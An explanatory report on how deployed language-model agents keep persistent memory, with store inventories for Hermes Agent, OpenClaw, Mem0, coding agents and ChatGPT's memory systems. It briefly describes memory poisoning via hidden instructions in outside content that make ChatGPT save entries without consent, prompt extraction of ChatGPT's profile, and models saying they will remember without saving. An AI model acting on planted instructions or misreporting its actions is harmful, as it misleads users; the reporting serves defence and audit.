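# Persistent memory in deployed language-model agents and what it retains

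## What persistent memory is and what counts as a retained fact

Persistent memory is information that a system built on a language model keeps after one session ends and can use in a later one. A session is one continuous run or conversation. The system may be a chat assistant or an agent. In an agent, the model also chooses actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and other software carries them out. These systems mostly keep text, such as a note that a customer prefers email, a record of an order that failed, or instructions for filling in a form. Some also keep program code. Developers add persistent memory because a language model on its own carries nothing over between conversations.

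### Why a session starts blank

A language model computes its output from its weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount at a time. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so something a user wrote last week can affect today's answer only if a program puts it back into the context window.

Even within a single chat, a developer normally sends the whole conversation again with every request, because the API for the Claude models is stateless, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests, but the thread expires five minutes after the last request. This is a serious limit for agents whose work runs over days. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, that "each new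 session begins with no memory of what came before".

A store is any place that holds persistent memory, such as a list, a file, a database or a code library, and each separately stored item is an entry. A store carries information from one session to the next without changing the model. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a simple case. At the start of a task, the model requests a view of a directory of files. The developer's application runs the request and returns the contents as text, which enters the context window. During the task, the model can request that the application create, edit, rename or delete files. The next session starts blank, but the model can still read the directory. The examples in the documentation include a request to remember that the customer Acme Corp prefers email follow-ups, and a file of refund policies. The first is about somebody the agent deals with and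 the second is about how to do a job, and most of what follows depends on that difference.

### What persistent memory is not

The context window is sometimes called memory too. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a "working memory", separate from the text on which the company trained the model. A large window does not make its contents persistent. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, those two models accept a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), enough for several long books. The model cannot read any of that text in the next session unless a program has saved it. Many agents also summarize their own earlier conversation to free up space, and such a summary becomes persistent memory only if a later session can read it.

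A model can also be made to retain something by changing its weights. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contrast fine-tuning, which permanently updates the weights through further training on chosen examples, with methods that work entirely in the prompt. Persistent memory has features of both, since it lasts but affects the output only through text that the system retrieves. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) formally defines memory this way, with a retrieval term that affects the output and weights that stay unchanged. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, use the term more broadly, counting information in the weights and in a model's hidden states as agent memory alongside the discrete external units they call token-level memory. The narrower sense is more useful for establishing what a system retains, because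 a person can open an external store, read an entry and delete it, but can't do the same with a sentence spread across billions of weights.

Memory is hardest to distinguish from a document collection. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a body of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) characterises RAG as typically stateless and read-only, working on a static corpus. But memory systems use much the same search machinery, and Hu and colleagues concede that the boundary has blurred as document systems have begun to revise their own contents. A workable test is whether the agent's sessions change the stored contents. For example, if an agent searches a company purchasing manual that it cannot edit and writes itself a note about one of the rules, the note is part of its memory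 but the manual is not. The rule is then stored in two places, and correcting the manual does not update the note.

### The cycle of writing, updating and retrieving

Let *M* be the contents of the store before a session *S*, and *M′* the contents afterwards. Then

*M′* = update(*M*, *W*(*S*))

where *W* is the write rule, the instruction or mechanism that decides what enters the store and in what form. When a later query *q* arrives,

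answer = *G*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *M′*))

where *R* is retrieval, which selects entries to place in the context window, and *G* is the model generating a response from the query and those entries.

The published formula closest to this one, in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), sets *M′* equal to *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*), where *U* is the user's input. Here *W* also takes the existing store as input, as it does in many real systems. However, a union can only add entries, and real updates do more. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, stresses that a well-designed update also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. This is why the formula above has a separate update function. Memory designs, including assistants' user profiles, paged memory, reflection stores, skill libraries and experience banks, differ largely in their choice of *W* and of the update function.

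For a fact from session 1 to reach an answer in session 5, the agent must write it to memory, preserve it through four updates and then retrieve it. Suppose, for illustration, that each update independently leaves a given entry intact with probability 0.95. The entry then survives four updates with probability 0.81, and fifty with probability 0.08.

A memory system can lose part of a fact when it stores it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) fed invented facts to four memory systems and inspected what each one stored. One fact was that a man named Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at 8 out of 10 or higher. The stored entries included the automatons and a motivation chart on his wall but left out the threshold. When asked about a day when his motivation was at 5 out of 10, the model answered that he might do some small related task, but the correct answer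 was no.

Losses of this kind are hard for the system itself to detect. In a test in *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers removed the figure from a record about a reduction in delivery lead times, leaving only "by a significant amount". The system answered in those words, and when the model reviewed its answer, it found no fault because the answer matched the record. A separate check found that the amount was missing, but the repair program could restore it only by rewriting the record from the original conversation, which therefore had to be kept.

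A memory system can store a fact correctly and then damage it during an update. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, 2026) shows the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, overwriting a fact about a car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter version kept the fact. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recorded every operation of several memory systems and traced wrong answers back to their origin. It found subtler damage in Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations, where some updates left an entry's content unchanged but gave it a new date.

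Deng and colleagues counted the add, update and delete operations in Mem0 and found that only about 1% were outright deletions. Researchers have also studied forgetting less than retrieval and writing. *Always-On Agents* (2026) classified 435 works by the stages of memory they deal with, and found 269 on retrieval, 200 on writing, 66 on forgetting and 27 on rolling back the effects of a bad record.

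A system that stores every conversation word for word loses nothing when it writes or updates memory, but it can still fail to retrieve what it stored. Garg and colleagues built such a system as a baseline. It did best on questions about conditional rules like Thorne's. It did worst on questions whose answers depended on several entries from separate conversations, because the entries were not linked and the search did not find them all.

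The model can also receive a correct entry and still give a wrong answer, which is a failure of *G*, not of the memory.

These distinctions matter for anyone who audits a store by questioning the agent. When an agent cannot answer, the fact may have been lost when the memory was written or updated, or it may still be in the store but not have been retrieved by that query. A wrong or empty answer is therefore not evidence of deletion. The model is also a poor judge of where the fault lies. *MemDoctor* reports a test in which a model read the whole memory trace of each of 215 failures in a single pass, and 74% of its first diagnoses attributed the failure to the answering stage. Repairs based on these diagnoses recovered 32% of the failures on questions other than yes/no ones, compared with 31% for answering again with step-by-step analysis. A version that checked one stage at a time recovered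 60%.

### Counterparty facts and procedural facts

A counterparty is a person, organisation or other agent that the system deals with or acts towards, including its own user. A counterparty fact is a retained statement about a counterparty's identity, preferences, behaviour, limits or relationships. A procedural fact is a retained statement or program about how something gets done, including rules, thresholds, required steps and tool quirks.

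Surveys usually sort memory differently, with terms from psychology. In the scheme Du uses, episodic memory holds particular events, semantic memory holds general knowledge, and procedural memory holds reusable skills. For an agent that handles returned goods, in his example, each return is an episode, the policy on damaged items is semantic, and the script for processing a return is procedural. This is a sensible way to design a memory store, but it does not show whom an entry concerns, since a customer's complaint and a server error are both episodes.

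*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by dividing memory into personal memory, about the user, and procedural memory, about how to act. Its results also give reason not to treat the two as separate. Of the 360 executable tasks in its test set, 303 needed both. A system that stored the two kinds separately completed about 85% of the required steps and checks on tasks that needed only one kind, and 78% on tasks where the user's circumstances determined which procedure was right. These were different tasks, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty and not from the separation. Separation could still do harm, because the assistant may hold the correct preference and the correct procedure with nothing to show that one governs the other.

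Six classes are enough to sort the contents of a store. The first three hold counterparty facts, in a broad sense, and the other three hold procedural facts.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Statements about the person or company the agent works for | The user writes dates day first |
| Third parties the user mentions | People or bodies known only through the user's words | The user's sister has a nut allergy |
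| Organisations and agents dealt with | Suppliers, customers and other software agents, with the people who act for them | Acme Corp prefers email follow-ups |
| Formal rules | Requirements that some authority has laid down | Items damaged within 7 days qualify for replacement |
| Unwritten practice | What people do regularly without a rule | Finance answers faster before noon |
| Tool behaviour | How a program or website responds | The first request of the day times out |

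A sister whom the user only mentions belongs near the top of the table because the system now holds information about her and she may not know it. She is not strictly a counterparty, since the agent never deals with her.

Some entries fit two classes. A supplier's minimum order, for example, is both a limit the supplier sets and a threshold the buyer has to observe. Asking who could make the entry false by changing their mind helps to choose between the classes. The supplier can lower its minimum, so the entry belongs in the class for organisations dealt with. A second label can record that it also governs a procedure.

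Each entry also needs to record its basis. A fact is *stated* if a person or document put it into words, *observed* if the agent saw the event itself, such as an error message, and *inferred* if it goes beyond any single message or event. In Du's example of an inferred fact, a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system concludes that the user prefers the day before the month. This is a reasonable inference from three observed corrections, but the three documents might all have been for the same British client. A later reader can tell whether an entry was stated, observed or inferred only if it has provenance, a record of the message, event or inference it came from.

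### The purchasing log

The following is an invented log of an agent that orders boxes for a company. It is short enough to run through any memory design.

- **Session 1.** Dana, the supplier's contact, states that the minimum order is 50 boxes.
- **Session 2.** An order for 4,800 euros passes. An order for 5,200 euros has to wait for a second signature.
- **Session 3.** The purchasing portal rejects an order that lacks a cost-centre code. The agent adds the code, and the portal accepts the retry.
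- **Session 4.** The supplier gives notice that Omar has replaced Dana and that the minimum is now 30 boxes.

Sorted by the scheme, the log yields entries like these:

| Session | Possible entry | Class | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana acts for the supplier | Organisation dealt with | Observed |
| 1 | The supplier's minimum order is 50 boxes | Organisation dealt with | Stated |
| 2 | 4,800 euros passed; 5,200 euros waited for a second signature | Formal rule or unwritten practice | Observed |
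| 2 | Orders above 5,000 euros need a second signature | Formal rule | Inferred |
| 3 | The portal rejected an order without a code and accepted it with one | Tool behaviour | Observed |
| 3 | Every order needs a cost-centre code | Formal rule or tool behaviour | Inferred |
| 4 | Omar has replaced Dana | Organisation dealt with | Stated |
| 4 | The supplier's minimum order is 30 boxes | Organisation dealt with | Stated |

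The log contains no facts about the user or about third parties the user mentions, although a system that builds user profiles might well infer something about the company's spending.

The 5,000-euro entry may be wrong. If the company has a fixed limit that depends only on the value of an order, the two events place it somewhere from 4,800 to 5,200 euros, and 5,000 is just the round number in between. The events also fit other explanations. The two orders total 10,000 euros, so the second signature might depend on a running total, or a cautious manager might have stopped that one order. Recording the two amounts keeps all these possibilities open, while recording a single threshold assumes one that the evidence cannot establish.

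Session 4 requires an update to the stored minimum order. Suppose that in session 5 the user asks for 40 boxes, which the old minimum of 50 forbids and the new one allows. A store that only adds entries now contains both minimums, so the answer depends on which of them is retrieved and whether they are dated. A store that replaces the old figure supports the right answer but can no longer show that the minimum was 50 in the earlier sessions. A careless update might change the contact's name to Omar but leave the minimum at 50, producing a stale entry under the new name.

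A system that looks for patterns could also infer from the same session that Omar is more flexible than Dana. Neither of them said so, and the supplier may have changed its terms for reasons unrelated to either of them. Under the scheme, this would be an inferred counterparty fact about two named people, and without provenance it would look the same as the minimum order that Dana stated.

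## Finding every place where an agent keeps memory

An agent usually keeps memory in more than one store. After session 1 of the purchasing log, the supplier's minimum of 50 boxes might be in a notes file, the transcript of the conversation with Dana, a search index made from that transcript, and last night's backup. Correcting the notes file doesn't change the other copies, so anyone who wants to know what the agent retains needs to list its stores first.

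### The inventory procedure

For each store, the inventory records its location, who can write to it, what triggers a write, its size limit, how its contents reach the context window and how long they last. Six steps will find most stores:

1. List every agent, every profile or account it runs under, and every outside service that receives its messages. Stores are often separate. In Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that people use from a terminal or a chat app, a terminal session in the default profile and a Telegram bot in another profile do not share notes, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*.
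2. Read the settings, the documentation and, if it is open, the source code. Note everything the program loads at the start of a session, everything the model can search later, and everywhere the program writes.
3. Copy the agent's files and databases, run a session that contains an invented fact, end the session, and compare the files with the copy.
4. Compare again after scheduled jobs have run, because some agents write memory at night.
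5. For each store, look for the copies that other software makes of it, including indexes, caches, exports and backups.
6. Ask the provider of each hosted service what it keeps. A comparison of local files cannot reach stores on a company's servers, such as ChatGPT's.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the comparison in step 3 to test whether agents save and reuse users' dubious claims. They started each run from a clean copy of the agent's workspace, compared that copy with the workspace after the first chat, and sorted the saved notes by file path.

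Opening every file that changed is safer than searching for the invented fact by its exact words. The model may have paraphrased the fact, and an index may store it as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A short test can also miss a store. OpenClaw, another open-source personal agent, writes to its notes just before it summarises a long conversation, so a conversation of five messages never triggers that write.

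### Four triggers for a write

The clearest trigger for a memory write is a direct user action, such as editing a memory file or approving an entry awaiting review. A request in chat to remember something is less reliable, because the model still has to carry it out. Nous Research says the most common complaint about Hermes Agent's memory is that the model replies that it will remember something but never calls the tool that saves the note. This happens often with small local models, below roughly 30 billion parameters. Users therefore need to check the file to confirm that a note was saved.

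A model can also make a tool call to save something nobody asked it to save. In Hermes Agent, the `memory` tool can add an entry, change part of one or remove one. An earlier version could also replace entries, but the developers removed that action because models used it to swap a few words and wiped out the other facts in the same entry.

Some systems make a second model call after a turn to extract memories. Hermes Agent runs such a review by default, using the same model that held the conversation unless the user chooses a cheaper one. When the review saves something, a short notice appears in the chat by default, but the review keeps saving memories even if the user turns the notices off. If an approval setting is on, Hermes Agent holds proposed entries in a queue until the user accepts or rejects them, so the queue belongs in the inventory too.

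The remaining trigger is the end of a session, when a program processes the whole transcript. Sessions can last longer than an auditor expects. Hermes Agent treats a Telegram chat as one continuous session that survives machine restarts, so the session can run for weeks unless the user resets it. A store that fills only when sessions end would stay empty all that time.

One store can have several triggers. Raw logs, indexes and backups need none of these four, because ordinary software writes them automatically.

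### What coding agents keep

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, April 2026) provides the best evidence of how much agents differ. Rombaut examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version, and recorded whether they kept anything between sessions.

| What later sessions can use | Agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, AutoCodeRover, DARS-Agent |
| Instructions or settings that people wrote | OpenHands, Aider |
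| Cached results of earlier runs | Agentless |
| The full history of past sessions | OpenCode |
| Notes the model chose to write | Cline, Gemini CLI |
| Notes a background process extracted from past sessions | Codex CLI |
| A memory service and two databases | Prometheus |

Rombaut counts OpenHands as having no persistent memory, because it loads project instructions but never writes or changes them. Rombaut does not classify the memory of Moatless Tools, the thirteenth agent. The agents without memory were generally built for benchmarks, where each task is independent, and those with memory for developers who return to the same project.

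In two of the agents, Cline and Gemini CLI, the model writes its own notes. Cline's model calls a tool that creates rule files in the project, and Gemini CLI's model calls one that adds lines to `GEMINI.md`. Both programs load these files into later sessions. Codex CLI creates memories after the work, rather than letting the model decide what to save during it. One model extracts memories from recent sessions, another merges them, and the program removes stale ones.

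An agent with no persistent memory may still leave records behind. SWE-agent and the others in the first row save trajectories, the step-by-step records of what the agent saw and did. These files can't influence later runs, which don't read them, but they can contain names, emails and prices. The inventory should list them and note that nothing loads them.

An agent's memory may also include files written by or for another program. Cline reads rule files made for two other coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, and `GEMINI.md` can include other files by reference.

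Rombaut left out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because its source code was not published. According to *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), Claude Code has both instruction files that people write, named `CLAUDE.md`, and files of notes that the model writes for itself. OpenClaw can import those notes, so its *Memory overview* gives their default location, a `memory` folder for each project under `~/.claude/projects`. Importing the notes creates a second copy and leaves the originals in place.

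### The files of a personal agent

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent can both save what they learn in a user profile, a general memory file and a set of skills, which are reusable instructions for a task. Letta, another agent framework, also keeps memory in files.

OpenClaw's profile, `USER.md`, holds the user's preferences, relationships and current projects, written as directives. `MEMORY.md` holds other lasting facts and decisions. OpenClaw normally loads both at the start of a session. It also keeps a daily notes file that the model can search, and after a reset it loads today's and yesterday's notes as well. People write the general instructions in `AGENTS.md`. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, reminders tied to an event, such as mentioning the changelog when a release comes up, go into a database table and expire after 90 days by default.

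OpenClaw runs a scheduled background consolidation, called dreaming, that moves material from the daily notes into `MEMORY.md`. An item must pass thresholds that depend partly on how often searches have returned it and how varied those searches were. Items from web pages, tool output or people other than the owner are excluded. This is a sensible defence against planted instructions, but it could leave related facts from the purchasing log in different files. If the buyer typed the old minimum of 50 boxes into the chat, and the notice of the new minimum of 30 arrived as external content, dreaming could promote only the old figure. The new one would stay in a daily note, and somebody who read only `MEMORY.md` would find the wrong minimum.

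The file on disk can also differ from what the model sees. If `MEMORY.md` is too long, OpenClaw keeps the whole file but loads a shortened copy. If OpenClaw's records mark the file as untrusted, OpenClaw doesn't load it automatically.

Hermes Agent uses the same two file names but sets much tighter limits: 2,200 characters for `MEMORY.md` (roughly 8 to 15 entries) and 1,375 for `USER.md` (roughly 5 to 10). A write that would exceed the limit fails, and the model has to shorten or remove something before trying again. New entries are saved to disk immediately, but Hermes Agent loads both files only at the start of a session, so a session that is already running does not have them in its prompt.

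Hermes Agent retains more than its limits might suggest, because it also stores every session in a database, `state.db`, and the model can search the original messages. Its skills are a third place to look. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes them as saved procedures that load into later sessions. According to the blog Remote OpenClaw, they are stored in `~/.hermes/skills/`, with one file per skill and no overall size limit. Running `hermes journey list` is a good starting point because it prints the memory entries and learned skills together, but it does not cover the session database. OpenClaw writes skills only if the user turns on a plugin for them, as Mao and colleagues did in all their runs.

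### How an extraction service writes memory

Some developers hand the work to a separate service, which receives the conversation and decides what to keep. Mem0 is one of these. In the original design, which Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe, each new pair of messages went through these steps:

1. Mem0 gave a language model the new pair, a summary of the whole conversation and the ten messages before the pair.
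2. The model returned a list of candidate facts.
3. For each candidate, Mem0 used embeddings to find the ten most similar entries in the store.
4. The model compared the candidate with those entries and chose one of four operations. ADD created an entry, UPDATE added complementary information to an existing one, DELETE removed an entry that the new fact contradicted, and NOOP changed nothing.
5. Mem0 carried out the operation.

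In session 4 of the purchasing log, a candidate fact would be that the supplier's minimum is now 30 boxes. The search should find the old entry of 50 boxes, and the model should choose DELETE for it because the two conflict. Nothing forces the model to do this, and deletions were rare in Deng and colleagues' count, which suggests that it seldom did. A variant that stored facts as a graph of people, things and relationships marked outdated relationships invalid instead of removing them.

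In April 2026 Mem0 dropped the comparison step. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the step was slow, updates sometimes erased important details, and deletions sometimes removed information that mattered later. The new version still looks up context and filters out duplicates, but it extracts facts in a single model call and only adds them to memory. Both the old minimum and the new one therefore stay in memory, and Mem0's search has to rank the new one higher.

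Mem0's score on LongMemEval, a test of questions about long chat histories, rose from 67.8 to 94.4 with the new version. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, the new version scored 64.1 overall at one million tokens but 35.7 on resolving contradictions, the lowest of its ten category scores. Determining which minimum applies requires resolving a contradiction of this kind.

Mem0 now stores the agent's own statements with the same weight as the user's, so "I have ordered 40 boxes" can become an entry even if the order later failed. It also keeps names and other key terms in a separate lookup layer, which links entries about the same person. Mem0 does not reprocess old entries, according to its *Platform*, a guide for customers moving to the new version. An inventory of an account that is a few years old may therefore include entries written under both the old and the new rules.

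An entry can also be hidden without being deleted. Mem0 hides expired entries from searches and lists by default, but still returns them to a program that requests them by ID. Its "memory decay" feature lowers the ranking of entries that have not been used for a while, without deleting them. In Cloudflare's Agent Memory, by contrast, a new fact supersedes an older one on the same topic. Because services differ, the inventory has to record the write rule of the service and version in use.

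### Stores that are easy to miss

OpenClaw's overview lists four memory files, and its developers promise "no hidden state". That fairly describes what the model can remember, but the list is far too short to serve as an inventory of everywhere memory is kept. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* also mentions conversation transcripts, archives of deleted transcripts, index entries, a cache of embeddings, earlier versions of rewritten memory files, and a diary of consolidations. In preview mode, the `memory forget` command reports which of these stores hold material from a chosen session. This helps find copies, but an empty result does not prove that nothing is left, because OpenClaw cannot trace handwritten notes, untracked paraphrases, exports or outside backups.

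Raw logs often hold the most information. Rombaut found that when the coding agent OpenHands shortens its context, it only inserts a marker and leaves the full record of events, including the removed text, unchanged. Codex CLI keeps two records of its sessions, a log file and a database. Aider instead replaces older messages in its working history with a summary.

Workflow software also saves checkpoints, states from which work can resume. An order waiting for approval needs one. AAIF recommends keeping checkpoints separate from lasting memory because each serves one unfinished task. But a checkpoint still contains the details of that task, and in the purchasing log, the checkpoint for the 5,200-euro order would outlast session 2.

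Shared team memory is harder to trace because an entry may come from a colleague's agent. Access to it is also harder to check. AAIF describes a test of MemClaw, a live shared-memory service, in which one way of fetching entries by ID initially bypassed the check on what each agent could read. Anyone taking an inventory of shared memory should therefore record who can read and write to each store, and test every route to the entries.

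Some research designs keep memory that nobody can read as text. In Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, the system compresses each session into a block of numbers of fixed size. Let *q*ₜ be the block for session *t*, and *h*ₜ the accumulated memory after that session. The memory starts as *h*₁ = *q*₁, and every later session changes it:

*h*ₜ = *z*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *z*ₜ) ⊙ *q*ₜ

Here ⊙ multiplies two blocks number by number, and the values of *z*ₜ, between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory stays. A small trained component computes *z*ₜ from the old memory and the new session. Before the model answers a question, a decoder turns *h*ₜ into a small set of adjustments to the model's weights. The weights themselves stay frozen, and the memory is a separate block of numbers that the operator can save and reuse.

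If every value of *z*ₜ were 0.9, session 1 would still have a weight of 0.73 in the memory after session 4. There is no entry for Dana to find or delete. To remove session 1 reliably, Dana would have to rebuild the memory from the other sessions, which is possible only if somebody kept them. Replacing the language model does not clear the memory, because a new decoder can make the same block work with a different model.

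RPMem is a research system, but its results give developers a reason to try the approach. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 85.5% on PERMA, a test of memory across ordered sessions, compared with 72.5% when the model read the full history. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that stored text is still valuable when an answer needs precise evidence and a source. For a store like RPMem's, an inventory can record the block's location and size and which sessions went into it, but an auditor can only learn what it contains by questioning the model.

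### An inventory for the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Hermes Agent and sends its conversations to Mem0's current service. The company also has a workflow database for orders awaiting approval, a memory the whole purchasing team shares, and nightly backups of the agent's files. The setup and entries are invented, but the Hermes Agent and Mem0 rows follow those products' documented behaviour.

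The table shows the state of the agent's memory after session 4, assuming the agent updated its memory file correctly. That file now names only Omar, but Dana's name is still in four other places.

| Store and location | Who writes | Trigger | Size limit | How it loads | How long it lasts | Contents from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User profile, `~/.hermes/memories/USER.md` | Model, user | User's command, tool call, review after a turn | 1,375 characters | In full at session start | Until someone removes it | None |
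| Memory file, `~/.hermes/memories/MEMORY.md` | Model, user | User's command, tool call, review after a turn | 2,200 characters | In full at session start | Until someone removes it | Omar is the contact; the minimum is 30 boxes |
| Skills, `~/.hermes/skills/` | Model, user | User's command, tool call, review after a turn | No overall limit | When a task calls for it | Deleted skills go to an archive | How to place an order, including the cost-centre code |
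| Session database, `~/.hermes/state.db` | Hermes Agent | Automatic | None | When the model searches it | Until someone deletes it | All four sessions in full, including Dana's messages |
| Extracted facts, Mem0's servers | Extraction model | Extraction after a turn | None set | Search results | Until someone deletes them; expiry only hides them | Dana and Omar; both minimums; both order amounts |
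| Name lookup, Mem0's servers | Mem0 | Automatic with each new entry | Unknown | Affects search ranking only | Unknown; ask Mem0 | Dana, Omar and the supplier |
| Order checkpoint, workflow database | Workflow software | An order pauses for approval | One record per order | When the order resumes | 30 days after the order closes | The 5,200-euro order and its missing signature |
| Team memory, shared database | Any team member or their agent | User's command, tool call | 10,000 entries | Search results | No expiry | "Orders above 5,000 euros need a second signature", an inference |
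| Backups, company server | Backup program | Nightly schedule | 90 copies | Only after a restore | 90 days | Older memory files with Dana and the minimum of 50 |

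## How consumer assistants build a profile of their user

Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT keep memory mainly about the user. Few users edit a memory file or set rules for what gets saved, so the company that makes the assistant decides what to keep about them. OpenAI has used three memory mechanisms in ChatGPT since 2024, and the newest can still use entries that the oldest wrote.

| | Saved memories (2024) | Chat-history profile (April 2025) | Current system (June 2026) |
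|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Usually a request to remember something | A background process that draws on past chats | A background process that draws on past chats and, for some users, other sources |
| Form | Short dated statements | Lists of observations, plus the user's recent messages | A prose summary sorted by topic |
| How it reaches the model | As a list at the start of each chat | As further lists at the start of each chat | ChatGPT selects what seems relevant |
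| What the user can see | Every entry | Nothing, unless the model prints it | A summary, and some of the sources behind an answer |

### Saved memories

OpenAI announced saved memories in February 2024 (Gaertner, *A Durable Synthesis of You*, 2026) and launched them that April (OpenAI, *Dreaming*, June 2026). The model saves a memory during a chat by calling a tool named `bio`. It relies on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, so it may not save a detail the user mentions in passing.

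In *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger examined how memory entries get back to the model. ChatGPT lists them in its system prompt, the text that comes before the user's messages in the context window. Each entry has a date and a short statement, such as that the user lives in Seattle.

The user can open this list, read each entry and delete it, which makes saved memories the easiest of the three mechanisms to check. But the entries go stale. A note that the user is travelling to Singapore in July is still there in August. Rehberger found that an attacker could hide instructions in outside content and make the model call `bio` without the user's consent. The date on the entry would not show that it came from a web page rather than the user.

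### The chat-history profile

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats, and free users began to get the feature in June. OpenAI now calls the process behind this feature the first version of "dreaming", its name for background consolidation in ChatGPT. It uses the same name for the system that replaced that version in 2026.

Users could switch the profile off but could not read it. Rehberger extracted it by asking ChatGPT, running o3, to list the sections of its system prompt. He repeated this in a second account. The headings below describe the system as of May 2025, with the number of entries he found, mostly in his main account.

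| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model Set Context | The saved memories, with their dates |
| Assistant Response Preferences | How the user seems to like answers (15 entries) |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Summaries of recurring subjects, some going back to 2023 (8 entries) |
| Helpful User Insights | Name, city, occupation, publications and similar facts (14 entries) |
| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 recent chats, with everything the user typed and none of ChatGPT's replies |
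| User Interaction Metadata | Device, subscription, account age, local hour, typical message length and similar data (17 entries in the web version) |

Many of the entries are inferences. In one, ChatGPT described Rehberger's approach to problems as analytical and structured, based on the tests he had run. It labeled that entry "Confidence=high", the same label it gave his first name. Every label he saw had this value, so a reader could not use the labels to tell what the user had stated from what the system had inferred.

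Such a printout is weaker evidence than a file on disk because the model can make things up as it prints. Rehberger saw ChatGPT present material from other sections as saved memories, and one overview mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. The headings are more reliable than the exact wording, since he found the same structure in both accounts.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes making a similar extraction. His prompt already named four of the headings, so their appearance in the output is weak evidence that they exist. The contents are more convincing because they fit him closely. They included his home town of Half Moon Bay, his fondness for pelicans and an experiment with prickly pear syrup. Several entries gave rough provenance in the form of a range of months when the subject had come up, but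 did not identify a particular chat. The metadata classed 25% of his recent messages as good interactions and 7% as bad. It also recorded him as active on 2 days in the last 1 day, so either the statistic or the printout was wrong.

Willison noticed the profile when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a large sign for Half Moon Bay. When he asked why, it replied that he had mentioned being there before. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could guess where a photo was taken, because ChatGPT already had information about where he lived.

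The profile did not let ChatGPT search old chats. Rehberger asked three times about specific one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and ChatGPT did not know of them. A single event could therefore drop out of memory once newer chats pushed it off the recent list, unless a summary included it. The original chat still remained in the user's history.

Both men are heavy users with unusual interests, so their profiles can't show what ChatGPT typically keeps. Audits of many people's stored memories, discussed later, are better evidence of that.

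### Dreaming since June 2026

OpenAI says the 2025 process was never good enough to work without saved memories. The version it began releasing in June 2026 is the new foundation for ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the old list of saved memories, which its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, calls "legacy". OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made the system practical to offer them.

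A background process combines information from many conversations and keeps revising the result. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes what users see as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Prose is easier to read than a list, but one sentence can merge details from several chats, which makes it harder to record where each detail came from.

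Besides past chats, ChatGPT can now draw on saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and country. An email can therefore supply facts that nobody typed into ChatGPT, including facts about its sender.

ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve an answer. It can also use remembered details in web searches, for instance by adding the user's diet to a search for restaurants. This personal information may then leave ChatGPT as part of the query.

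Users can now see much more than in 2025. They can read and correct a summary of the main points in memory, and a list of sources under an answer can show which chat, file or email contributed to it. OpenAI added the source list in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI states that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it does not display individually, and that the source list may miss some of what shaped an answer. An auditor who copies the summary therefore gets only a sample of the memory, whereas the old list showed every saved entry.

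Neither the post nor the help page includes a schedule for the background updates or any rule on what ChatGPT may retain about people the user mentions, both of which an inventory needs.

Memory also has boundaries inside the product:

- **Accounts.** Each account keeps its own memory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), so a person with one account for work and another for home has two profiles.
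- **Projects.** A project is a group of chats with shared instructions and files. Since August 2025 users have been able to give a project its own memory. Its chats can then refer to each other but not to chats outside, and outside chats cannot refer to them.
- **Temporary chats.** These never create or update memories. In 2024 they could not use existing ones either, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained at the time. Users now choose at the start whether a temporary chat may read their memory. If they save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and can feed the profile.
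- **Regulated workplaces.** In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces, the new system is off by default. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter protected health information when they use it.

A company that deals with competing suppliers can use the project setting to keep what one supplier said out of chats about another.

### What OpenAI set out to improve

OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory should carry useful context into later chats, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. The company compared the three generations of memory, as used by Plus and Pro subscribers, on each of these aims.

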